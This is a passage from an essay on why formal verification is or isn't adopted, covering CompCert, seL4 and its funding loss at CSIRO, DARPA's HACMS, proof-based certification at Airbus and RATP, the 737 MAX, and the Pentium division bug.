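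More users have followed. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how Framatome, a French nuclear company, uses CompCert for software that shuts reactors down safely. *Software is infrastructure* reports that Airbus has adopted CompCert as part of a move from testing to proof. In early 2026, CompCert was approved for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional aircraft. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this is the first time a manufacturer of critical avionics can count the use of a compiler towards certification. Proofs about the source code can then replace some tests of the machine code. AbsInt doesn't estimate the savings, and the CompCert project's website calls the qualification "a huge effort".

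### Why GCC and LLVM kept everyone else

Whether CompCert makes a program faster or slower depends on what the buyer used before.

| Compared with | CompCert's code |
|---|---|
| Airbus's compiler, optimisation off | Worst-case time 10.6% lower |
| MTU's compiler, optimisation off | Worst-case processor load 28% lower |
| GCC, optimisation level 1 (2009) | 7% slower |
| GCC, optimisation level 2 (2009) | 12% slower |

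The GCC figures come from Leroy's own small set of test programs. An undated AbsInt flyer gives a 20% gap at optimization level 3.

For an ordinary company, the slowdown can easily cost more than the bugs. Suppose a company spends £10 million a year on computing, in proportion to running time. Code that runs 12% slower then costs an extra £1.2 million a year. Even if CompCert were free, switching from GCC would save the company money only if miscompilations cost it more than that.

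The gap is hard to close because every new optimisation needs a proof. Framatome's generated code contains long runs of instructions that copy signals, and Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert compiled them poorly. CompCert turned each copy into machine code in an unproved part of the compiler, where adding complicated optimisations would have been risky. They instead wrote a new proved pass and changed CompCert's model of memory. This made the unproved part smaller, but it took a lot of work to improve how the compiled code copies data.

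AI may greatly reduce the labor such work takes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI agent proved one pass of another verified compiler, CertiRocq. The agent wrote 7,800 lines in about four days, using as a model an earlier proof of comparable size that had taken the paper's author several months by hand.

Many companies could not use CompCert even if it were as fast as GCC, because it compiles only C and supports only a few processor families. GCC and LLVM support C++ and other languages, target many more processors, and are free for commercial use.

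Most developers also lose little from a miscompilation. Yang and colleagues quote a compiler expert who says that software vendors with complex code usually have to turn off the optimiser for a file or two, whichever compiler they use. This is a minor nuisance. If the bug reaches customers, they bear much of the loss, as Kleppmann argues about software bugs in general.

Even buyers who need certification have alternatives to CompCert. HighTec, a German compiler company, sells a C and C++ compiler that the inspection body TÜV NORD has approved for the most demanding level of the car industry's safety standard, according to Electronic Specifier's *HighTec's latest C/C++ compiler achieves ISO 26262*. AdaCore describes how engineers qualified a Rust compiler by choosing a subset of the language, specifying it and linking tests to the specification. Qualification provides weaker evidence than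 a proof, but it satisfies assessors and works for languages that CompCert can't handle. It may also get cheaper. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls compiler qualification one of the largest and least discussed costs of certification, and proposes that manufacturers share the evidence for GCC and LLVM.

### Market failure or small need?

This is partly a market failure. Developers will pay too little for a safer compiler because their customers bear part of the losses from compiler bugs. The proof is also expensive to produce and free to copy, which is a standard argument for public funding. The fee for commercial use keeps out companies that would benefit a little, although it helps pay for maintenance. The proof was also worth less to aircraft manufacturers than it could have been during the twelve years between AbsInt's licence agreement and the first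 certification credit in aviation.

But CompCert's market seems to be small mostly because companies have little need for it. Compiler bugs are rare compared with programmers' own mistakes, and ordinary testing catches many of them. Even companies that bear their own losses would have to accept slower code and give up C++ to use it. Inria and AbsInt could test this judgement by making commercial use free for a few years, and if hardly anyone switched, that would show that price was not the obstacle.

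A shortage of proof experts does not explain the low demand either, since a company can use CompCert without employing anyone who can write a proof. The shortage does limit supply, because it slows the work of adding optimisations and supporting more languages and processors. If AI removes that limit and CompCert's successors become as fast and versatile as GCC, buyers will be able to get the proof without giving anything up, and it will become clear how many of them want it.

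## seL4: a proved kernel whose research group lost its funding

Few companies need a proved compiler. The case for proving an operating system kernel is stronger, because every program on the machine depends on it. The kernel is the part of the operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. It controls which program runs next, which memory each program may use and how programs exchange messages, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it does only the jobs that need unrestricted hardware access. Device drivers, for example, run outside it as ordinary programs.

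The Trustworthy Systems group in Sydney finished the first proof of seL4 in 2009. In May 2021 Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, disbanded the group and said its own priority was AI.

### What the proof establishes and assumes

seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that name an object, such as a block of memory, and list what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for a block of memory can neither read nor change it. This lets engineers run an untrusted program next to a critical one on the same computer.

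*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each operation does, an executable specification states how, and the C code is what runs. For example, the scheduler picks the next thread (a running program or part of one). The abstract specification requires only that it pick some thread that is ready to run, or else a special idle thread. The executable specification describes a search through queues, starting with the highest priority, and the C code carries out that search.

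The team proved that the executable specification permits everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification permits everything the executable one can do. But the abstract specification would also permit a scheduler that ignored priorities, so it does not by itself guarantee that urgent work goes first.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and never follows an invalid pointer, whatever the programs running on it do. In 2009 the assumptions were that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches all worked correctly. The team later extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the C compiler. It also proved that no program can change or obtain another's data without permission, provided engineers configure the system correctly.

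The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program may still be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The proofs also cover only a single processor core.

Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof of that code had properly begun, and the proof found another 144. In one case, the interrupt controller signalled "no interrupt" with the value 255, but one line of the kernel checked for zero. Many of the bugs were this simple, yet could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

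### What the proof cost, and what changes cost

The figure of 20 person-years covers the proof of correctness. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), breaks down the effort, including later work:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proofs for seL4 | 11.5 |
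| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Extending the proof to machine code | 2 |

The first three rows come to $362 per line of C. The team estimated that a second kernel would need only 8 person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools already existed. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of conventional development at about $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security standard. The 2009 paper gives this figure as $10,000, a typing error the team later corrected.

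The comparison probably favors seL4 slightly, because it uses a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and the team's figure excludes an outside evaluation. The proof looks more expensive when compared with ordinary software. Gernot Heiser, who founded the group, wrote in *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, had cost a half to a third as much per line as seL4.

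CompCert took far less work than seL4, and *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests two reasons. A compiler has a short specification, while nobody can state concisely what a kernel should do. Engineers can also prove a compiler correct one pass at a time, but the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

This dependence also means that some changes take a lot of work. Most of the proof effort went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. For example, every link in a list must point to the right neighbour. Anyone who adds an invariant has to prove that every kernel operation preserves it, even operations unrelated to the new feature.

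A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones also took a day to write, and updating the proof took less than a week. But adding a new kind of capability for replying to messages took about a person-year of proof work, or 17% of the original effort, even though it changed less than 5% of the code. Keeping seL4 verified as it develops therefore requires people who know the proof well.

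Speed was less of a problem for seL4 than for CompCert. Sending a short message between programs, the operation that matters most in a microkernel, took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 206 in OKL4, a fast unverified kernel.

### DARPA's test on a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, tested whether formal methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. The researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Other teams worked on ground vehicles. ARIA later took HACMS as a precedent for its own programme on AI.

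DARPA hired professional attackers and gave them the documents and source code. The main tests excluded hardware attacks and attacks that required physical access.

| Test | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks of unrestricted access | They took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Six weeks of remote attacks | They could not break in |
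| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of a Linux system on board | They destroyed the camera software but could not disturb the flight |
| Helicopter in February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely |

seL4 came in only in the second phase. It divided the computer that directs the mission into two compartments, one for security-critical code and the other for Linux and the camera software. For the 2017 flight, described in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a safety pilot sat in the helicopter during the attack and did not touch the controls.

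These results come from comparing the vehicles before and after a complete redesign. Besides using a proved kernel, the engineers had isolated the critical parts, made the vehicles reject unauthenticated messages and rewritten much of the control software in a language that rules out common memory errors. An unverified kernel in the same design might have stopped the same attackers. Six weeks without a successful attack is also weaker evidence than a proof because, like a fuzzing run without failures, it covers only what was tried.

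HACMS shows that other engineers can build on the work of a few experts. Boeing's own engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work on the helicopter, using a kernel that the experts had already proved.

### Why defence contractors gain little

Fisher and her co-managers hoped that military agencies would start requiring proofs in their contracts, and that companies would then use the same skills for civilian products such as pacemakers. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress told the Department of Defense to study the methods. This was much weaker than a requirement to use them.

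Writing from inside DARPA, Richards explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* why contractors have little reason to adopt formal methods on their own. The government pays for the development of a weapon system, then buys copies at a price that gives the manufacturer a reasonable profit. A better design method therefore earns the company a return only during development, not over the decades the military uses the system.

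Suppose adopting formal methods costs a contractor $5 million, saves it $3 million in testing and saves the air force $50 million in later repairs (all invented numbers). The country gains $48 million, but the contractor loses $2 million and could have spent the $5 million on a new capability that might win it the next contract.

The savings are also hard to demonstrate. Richards writes that a flaw in a system already in use costs 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one found at the earliest stage of design. But once engineers have removed a flaw early, nobody can know what it would have cost later. Companies also compete on their engineering processes and see an overhaul as risky. So they have mostly adopted formal methods for narrow tasks, such as generating test cases, where a manager can count the hours of labour saved.

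This shortfall is structural in the sense defined earlier, and would remain even if verification experts were plentiful. Richards proposes that the government pay for pilot projects and change certification rules to accept proofs as evidence. A contract that paid the manufacturer a share of later savings would address the incentive more directly, although someone would still have to estimate the savings.

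### Five years of cuts

The seL4 team began at NICTA, a research organisation the Australian government set up around 2003. The government later stopped funding NICTA, which merged with part of CSIRO in 2016 to form a unit called Data61. The fullest account of what followed is Heiser's *A Story of Betrayal* (2022). Heiser was a party to the dispute and is plainly angry, so his account needs some caution, particularly on motives.

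According to Heiser, the group had used large outside grants to hire many people on fixed-term contracts. When budgets tightened, managers could cut these posts by not renewing the contracts. The managers pointed to a coming "funding cliff", since HACMS and other projects were about to end. Heiser had saved money to cover the gap, but CSIRO took it. The core seL4 team lost more than a quarter of its staff within about a year. In April 2017 the director of the relevant DARPA office wrote to Data61 asking it not to defund the group.

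New grants arrived in 2017, but the cuts resumed as the projects they funded neared their end. In September 2020, Data61 stopped funding staff whom the University of New South Wales (UNSW) had hired on its behalf.

A month later, the US Air Force renewed a grant for the group's work on timing leaks. CSIRO accepted the money and returned it a few weeks later. Heiser asked CSIRO to pass the grant to UNSW, as it had once done with money from Intel for another university, but CSIRO refused. By May 2021 the group had lost half its staff, and about 20 full-time posts remained across CSIRO and UNSW.

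### The decision of May 2021

CSIRO announced A$100 million over four years for five growth areas, including AI. Less than two weeks later, it confirmed it would disband Trustworthy Systems, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Staff would move to AI projects or leave. The wider restructuring put up to 70 jobs at Data61 at risk, while CSIRO created about 100 new positions. The technology news site InnovationAus reported that the government had also just budgeted A$124 million for AI.

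CSIRO told the press that formal methods were a "mature area of technology" with good support elsewhere. On 3 June its chief executive, Larry Marshall, told a Senate committee that he saw little chance of building an Australian industry on seL4 because it was open source. He also regretted that Qualcomm, the American chip company, had licensed the technology for a one-off fee and paid no royalties, though it went into two billion mobile devices. InnovationAus quotes him as saying that a company based on the work was "not really feasible in Australia", and that CSIRO had chosen to pursue AI instead.

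Heiser disputed nearly all of this:

- **Maturity.** In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, Heiser compared CSIRO's view to calling combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. Nobody had yet proved seL4 free of timing leaks or verified it for several processor cores. Proofs about complete systems were further off still.
- **Qualcomm.** *There’s more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) points out that the licence concerned an earlier kernel, L4, which the group had last worked on in 2006.
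- **Fit with AI.** Carmakers, including Li Auto and NIO, had chosen seL4 as a base for self-driving software. If hackers can take over the computer underneath, a safe driving algorithm is of little use.
- **Consistency.** CSIRO had told unions that it was leaving areas that lacked critical mass, cutting-edge science "and/or" market demand. In *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), Heiser asks how a technology could lack demand and yet be well supported by outsiders.

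Heiser's argument about maturity is convincing, because the open problems were real and the work on timing leaks had won three best-paper awards. The point about Qualcomm is correct but does not help much, because L4 brought in a fee, whereas anyone can use seL4 for free. The last two statements do not necessarily contradict each other, since a free product can have many users and few paying customers.

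### Rescue and recovery

Less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed it was disbanding the group, UNSW's computer science school agreed to fund it until the end of the year. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reported that Li Auto and Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, had shown interest in acquiring the team. Most of CSIRO's outstanding contracts moved to the university, but one partner cancelled a project worth several million dollars.

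Heiser reported in *TS in 2022* (2022) that by March 2022 the group had raised more research money in ten months than in any earlier year, most of it from governments. But many experienced people had left. Several verification specialists left in April 2021 to found a company, Proofcraft, and others joined firms that use seL4. The group filled the gaps with its largest intake of students and graduates in over a decade.

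Industry now does most seL4 development, and the university concentrates on research. The seL4 Foundation, which the group helped set up in 2020 under the Linux Foundation, coordinates the work and collects contributions from members. So CSIRO was partly right that others could support the existing kernel, although the research still needed public money.

Trustworthy Systems' *Real-world engagement* page describes the group's later work, including a device that shields utilities' control systems from the internet and another that displays information from networks with different levels of secrecy on one screen. DARPA is also funding the group to build LionsOS, an operating system on top of seL4, and to develop a repeatable way to verify its parts. In September 2026, five years after CSIRO called the field mature, members were still working on timing leaks and presented their progress at the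 annual seL4 summit in Vancouver (Trustworthy Systems, 2026).

### Competition with AI, or weak revenue?

AI influenced the final decision. CSIRO was creating more positions than it put at risk, so it was moving resources and not just saving money. Twenty people at an assumed A$200,000 each would cost A$4 million a year. If CSIRO had split its A$100 million evenly over five areas and four years, each area would have received A$5 million a year. Closing the group could free a useful sum for AI, although outside funders were paying part of the group's costs.

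But AI doesn't explain the first cuts, which came more than four years earlier. Fixed-term contracts and the gap between grants explain those better. Marshall's remarks about royalties and start-ups suggest that CSIRO would have doubted seL4's value even without an AI strategy. An agency that wants to create Australian companies and collect licence fees will see little return from free software whose best-known users are American and Chinese, however useful they find it.

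The group was good at winning grants, so "weak revenue" needs some qualification. Heiser believes the group brought in more money from sources other than Australian taxpayers than any other part of Data61, but he has no figures to prove it. Its income was irregular and came from research contracts, which pay for work but don't provide continuing royalties.

The returned Air Force grant is harder to explain by a lack of money. Staff positions may have been scarcer than money. Heiser mentions that Data61 had a limit on its number of staff, so each verification researcher would take a place that an AI researcher could fill, even if someone else paid the salary. This is a guess, because Heiser rejects CSIRO's justification for returning the money but does not say what it was.

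None of CSIRO's stated reasons concerned a shortage of experts or AI's ability to use more computing power, so the case gives little direct support to the expert-supply hypothesis. It does show a related weakness, that expert-dependent methods are vulnerable to gaps in funding. A laboratory that mostly rents computers can stop for a year and start again. When Trustworthy Systems lost people, two of its projects ran badly late, and it could not easily rehire people with the same skills because most of its staff had other job offers within days of the announcement. A few months of bridging money from UNSW preserved a team that had taken well over a decade to build.

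## Aircraft and railways: where certification pays for proof

The seL4 group relied on successive research grants, whereas Airbus and RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, have routinely used proofs in building aircraft and train control systems for more than twenty years. Assessors must accept the evidence that critical software is safe before it can go into service on aircraft or railways, and that evidence is expensive whether it consists of tests or proofs.

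### What aircraft regulators ask for

Aircraft manufacturers normally certify software under DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, lets a company use another method if the method ensures equivalent safety and EASA approves it.

The standard has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. A failure at level A could bring down the aircraft, while one at level E has no effect on safety. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) write in *Formalise to automate* that Airbus software for flight controls, warnings and communication is usually at levels A to C, and maintenance software at D or E.

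For the higher levels, engineers first write requirements for the whole program, then more detailed ones for each function, and then the code. At each step they have to show that the result complies with the step before. They test the finished program against both sets of requirements, and colleagues review the tests.

They must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level A requires complete "modified condition/decision coverage", as Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, explain. Tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program applies the brakes if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or automatic braking is on. One test is enough to run the braking code, but the standard requires at least four:

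| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Automatic braking on | Brakes applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the lever, and tests 3 and 4 for automatic braking. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, and a large program contains thousands of decisions. If the tests miss a case, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is unnecessary.

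*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work. At Airbus, verification accounted for about 70% of development costs in 2018.

### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets companies replace some of these tests with proofs. An engineer writes each function's requirements as a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what will then be true afterwards. For the midpoint function in binary search, the first condition is 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high* and the second is *low* ≤ *mid* ≤ *high*.

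A proof covers every input, so it makes little sense to measure which lines of code have been run. DO-333 replaces this measure, called structural coverage, with other checks. The company has to prove every requirement and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. It has to show that the contracts give an output for every possible input, and that no output depends on data it shouldn't. It must also search the code for parts that no requirement calls for. This search remains partly manual, because a practical tool would miss some of these parts and DO-178C does not accept tools that can miss errors. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) also notes that DO-333 emphasizes sound methods, which never pass a faulty program as correct.

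Most proofs concern the source code, so the company also needs evidence that compilation preserves the code's meaning, which CompCert helps provide. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory. Souyris and colleagues point out that these tests also reveal faults in the hardware, which is often as new as the software.

### Proof instead of unit tests at Airbus

In 2002, before the standard provided for proof, Airbus engineers started using a proof tool called Caveat instead of unit tests, which check one function at a time. They had to persuade the authorities to accept this as an alternative method. Proofs then replaced some of the testing on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

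The tool proves each function separately, with simple stand-ins for the other functions it calls. This keeps the proofs small enough for software to find most of them automatically. But it cannot detect when one function was written with a wrong assumption about what another does, so engineers still test the assembled program.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) describes the first two years of a process that Airbus has made mandatory for all new avionics software it develops itself. About 60 developers wrote 3,315 C functions for three products. They proved 98.5% of them and tested the other 50 or so. Developers had to write loop invariants, which GPUVerify tries to generate automatically, for 336 functions. They had to guide the proof by hand for only 75.

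Each developer took a 12-day course beforehand. Specialists had built the tools and still provided support, and many of the developers would have encountered formal methods at engineering school. Coding rules also kept programmers away from features of C that make proofs hard. Under these conditions, a few experts can support many ordinary programmers, so a shortage of experts need not stop a company willing to restrict how it writes software.

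The savings are less certain. *Software is infrastructure* notes that Airbus has not published financial estimates and cites industry surveys that suggest savings of 30–50%. In 2018 Airbus engineers aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. They had not reached that target and had no definite measurements, but they were confident of reaching 50%. Because the engineers' hopes were for a process they had built themselves, the decision to make it mandatory is better evidence that Airbus finds it worthwhile.

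### Astrée and its false alarms

A proof about one function usually assumes that the rest of the program has no serious errors, such as writing outside an array. Airbus checks for such errors with Astrée, an analyser developed at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris.

Astrée calculates a range for each variable that is certain to include every value the variable can take. If the range for an array index is 0 to 10 but the array has only four cells, Astrée raises an alarm. If it raises no alarms, none of these errors can happen, provided the engineers described the inputs correctly.

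However, the ranges can be too wide and cause false alarms. One Airbus program found its place in a table by adding an offset to a starting position. The starting position was at most 1,117 and the offset at most 341, so Astrée allowed for positions up to 1,458, far beyond the valid data, and raised an alarm. The alarm was false because large starting positions never occurred together with large offsets.

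Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how they dealt with the alarms for a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run took six hours on a PC and produced 467 alarms. Many came from a single operation that made the calculated ranges grow enormously. Airbus could not fix this itself, so it sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who added a new setting that reduced the alarms to 327. Many of the rest came from a formula that divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. Astrée could not establish that the entries always differed until an engineer set it to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms.

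At least one of these was a real error. The program checked that two inputs were large enough before dividing by their sum, but it read them again for the division, and by then both could have changed to zero. The engineers eventually reduced the count to zero.

Other programs needed less work. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the Airbus A340's flight-control software, with 132,000 lines of C, had no such errors. But *INS*, a project summary from the French research agency ANR, reports that it took four years to build a version that could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in which several tasks run at once. That version still raised many alarms.

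More computing power would not have removed the 467 alarms, because that work depended on the few people who could improve the analyser, and their time was scarce. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a tool this specialised needs a one-to-one relationship between supplier and customer. An aircraft manufacturer can manage such a relationship, but a supplier would find it hard to offer one to thousands of small companies.

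### Driverless trains and the B method

RATP's interest in proof goes back to SACEM, a train control system from 1989. After the developers had tested the software, engineers derived a formal specification from it and tried to prove that the two agreed. They found 10 unsafe bugs that the tests had missed, according to *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014).

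RATP wanted proof from the start for line 14, which opened in 1998 without drivers. The supplier, Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, used the B method, in which developers begin with a specification written using sets and logic. Then, in a process called refinement, they replace it in steps with versions closer to code, proving each time that the new version does only what the previous one allows.

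In an invented example, a train may move only if the set of open doors is empty. A developer refines the set into a number *n* and states that *n* always equals the number of open doors. When door *d* closes, the specification removes *d* from the set, and the refined version subtracts 1 from *n*. The method's software tool then generates a proof obligation, a statement that someone has to prove. In this case, the statement is that the set without *d* has *n* − 1 members.

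This is false if *d* was already closed. Suppose two doors are open and a faulty sensor reports twice that the first has closed. Then *n* falls to 0, and the train can leave with the second door open. The developer cannot prove the obligation, and so discovers the mistake before there is any code to test.

Line 14 needed over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, reports that engineers on large B projects proved 3.3% to 8.1% of the obligations by hand, or 1,400 to 2,200 of them, and left none unproved. These figures imply totals of roughly 27,000 to 42,000 obligations, most of which software proved automatically.

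RATP dropped unit and integration tests for the proved software but kept functional tests and trials on the line, which revealed no bugs in it. CLEARSY, which sells the main B tool, reports in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that the software is still in service after more than 25 years and that the line has grown. The SACEM result is stronger evidence for proof than this record, because engineers applied both tests and proofs to the same SACEM software.

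The method spread through the suppliers that used it. When RATP automated line 1, Siemens developed the control software in B, as it had for line 14. Siemens and Alstom, which at one time held about 80% of the world metro market, both reuse B models from one metro to the next. RATP has also worked with Thales to prove the safety of signalling systems on its network, using tools from Prover Technology (*Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes*).

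### What the railway standard requires

Railway engineers assign each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 4, dangerous failures of a function must occur less than once in 100 million hours, according to a table reproduced by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 34,000 years of running the system without a failure, so the software standard prescribes techniques instead.

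For many years that standard was EN 50128, which "highly recommended" formal methods for specifying and designing software at the higher levels. It did not require them, because a company could use another technique if it justified the choice (AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*). EN 50716 replaced the old standard, which lapsed in October 2026, according to the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024). The new standard also highly recommends tests and coverage measurements at all four levels (Verifysoft's *EN 50716 Railway Applications*).

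Proof on the Paris metro predates these standards. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards* lists SACEM and line 14 among the successes that shaped them. As a customer, RATP wanted proof and had engineers who could assess it, and CLEARSY says its tool would not exist otherwise.

### How certification changes the cost comparison

An aircraft manufacturer compares the cost of a proof with the cost of certification tests, whereas an ordinary software company compares it with the cost of a few tests. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates that tests against the detailed requirements take two days per function. At that rate, testing the 3,315 functions at Airbus would take about 30 person-years. If proof halved that, it would save 15 person-years, while the 12-day course for 60 developers takes just over three. This rough calculation leaves out the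 cost of building the tools, which French and European research programmes helped to fund.

Long product lives make proof more attractive. Dassault Aviation used automatic tools to show that its business jets' flight-control software stays within safe limits when inputs are abnormal. Setting up the analysis for a program of roughly 50,000 lines took an expert about a month, about as long as checking by hand, so it saved no time on the first release. For later releases, engineers could rerun the analysis with little effort instead of repeating the manual check. Moy and Ledinot estimated that this saved about a person-month per release.

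Airbus and Dassault can keep such savings because they maintain their own software for as long as they support the aircraft. The defence contractors that Richards described mostly cannot keep them, because the military pays for later repairs.

Yet most companies that follow DO-178C still rely on tests. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* says few are considering proof, because they expect it to be expensive and would have to qualify the proof tool by producing evidence that it can be trusted. The paper proposes using proof technology to generate tests instead, which engineers who know nothing about formal methods can review like any others. Rolls-Royce has used an automatic program checker in this way. Xavier Dormoy and Dion (2025), in *Alternative DO-178C Verification Workflow for Enhanced Productivity*, describe a commercial product that also generates low-level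 tests, with the promise of large savings.

As tests get cheaper, companies have less reason to switch to proof. Certification can make proof worth the money, but mainly for a company that has already built the tools, trained its staff and won the regulator's trust, which took Airbus years. Even after DO-333 appeared, NASA expected companies and authorities to need more guidance, and paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples (NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*).

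### Slow standards and few suppliers

The previous version of the aviation standard dates from 1992. The committee that revised it was approved in December 2004 and finished in 2011, nine years after Airbus had begun replacing tests with proofs. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), its members wanted to update the rules "without raising the bar". The revised standard permits proof at every level but does not require it.

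The market is also small, which limits how many proof engineers certification can keep employed. A tool with only a handful of customers can easily lose its support, and by 2018 Caveat had become obsolete and Airbus was having to replace it. A small market does make it easier for a method to spread, since two or three suppliers can bring it to most of the world's new metros.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

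Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A control program that relied on this one sensor then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The main fault was in Boeing's specification for the program, not in its code. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

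Engineers could probably have proved that the code met its requirements, but the aircraft would have been just as dangerous. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code, and that formal methods cannot ensure that software requirements capture what makes the whole system safe. They also reported that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented requirements since the 1992 standard appeared. If so, testing was already preventing the worst coding errors in aviation. Proof has probably made aviation certification cheaper, but it is hard to show that it has saved lives.

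Proofs about a whole system could catch some faulty requirements. If engineers had written down that no single sensor failure may endanger the aircraft, an analysis that included sensor failures could have exposed the problem. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes how RATP is extending proof from software to complete railway systems. But an analysis of the 737 MAX would also have needed a description of how pilots react, and if Boeing's engineers had used their own assumption about this, a valid proof could have led to a wrong conclusion.

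### Machine learning in aircraft

The usual evidence under DO-178C does not suit neural networks. Engineers cannot trace each of a network's millions of learned numbers to a requirement. Structural coverage is also nearly useless. A typical network performs the same sequence of calculations on every input, so a single test can exercise almost all of the code.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE therefore set up a joint group in 2019 to write a separate standard for machine learning in aviation. The European regulator's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act on their own. Railway standards have changed even less. EVS's draft amendment *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026) would clarify the provisions on machine learning without changing the technical requirements, partly because standards for AI in safety-critical fields are still limited.

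The tools aircraft manufacturers already use suggest what they would want from proofs about neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* concludes from Airbus's tools that methods should be sound, even when the computer rounds its arithmetic, and should run automatically. Someone also has to write the contract that specifies what the network must do, but a company that trains a network to recognise a runway usually does so because nobody can write down exactly what a runway looks like in an image.

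## Intel and Amazon: companies that pay for proof themselves

Without proofs, Airbus and RATP would have had to pay for certification tests. No regulator asks Intel to prove that its processors divide correctly, or Amazon to prove that its cloud service applies customers' access rules. Both companies pay for such proofs anyway because a mistake could be very expensive, as Intel learned in 1994.

### The Pentium division bug

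Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers with a method twice as fast as its predecessor's. The method produced the answer digit by digit, like long division on paper. At each step, the processor compared the remainder *p* with the divisor *d* and picked the next digit *q*, which could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. To save time, it looked *q* up in a table, using only the first few bits of *p* and *d*. The digit did not have to be exact, because a later negative digit could correct one that was too large.

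The method works as long as the ratio *p*/*d* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Each step subtracts *q*, the digit given by the table, from the ratio and multiplies the result by 4. If the ratio is 2.6 and the table gives 2, the next ratio is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is within the limits. If the table gives 0, the next ratio is 10.4, and no later digit can correct the error. Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2.

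Intel blamed a script that left out the entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, instead traces the gaps to a mistake in the inequality that defined the table's edge. Either way, an attempt to prove that every step keeps the ratio within its limits would have failed at those five entries.

The Pentium got only about one in 9 billion random divisions wrong, and most of those errors were too small to matter. Intel estimated that a typical user would see one every 27,000 years. But anyone could reproduce the bug in a spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying by 3,145,727 should return 4,195,835, but the Pentium returned 4,195,579.

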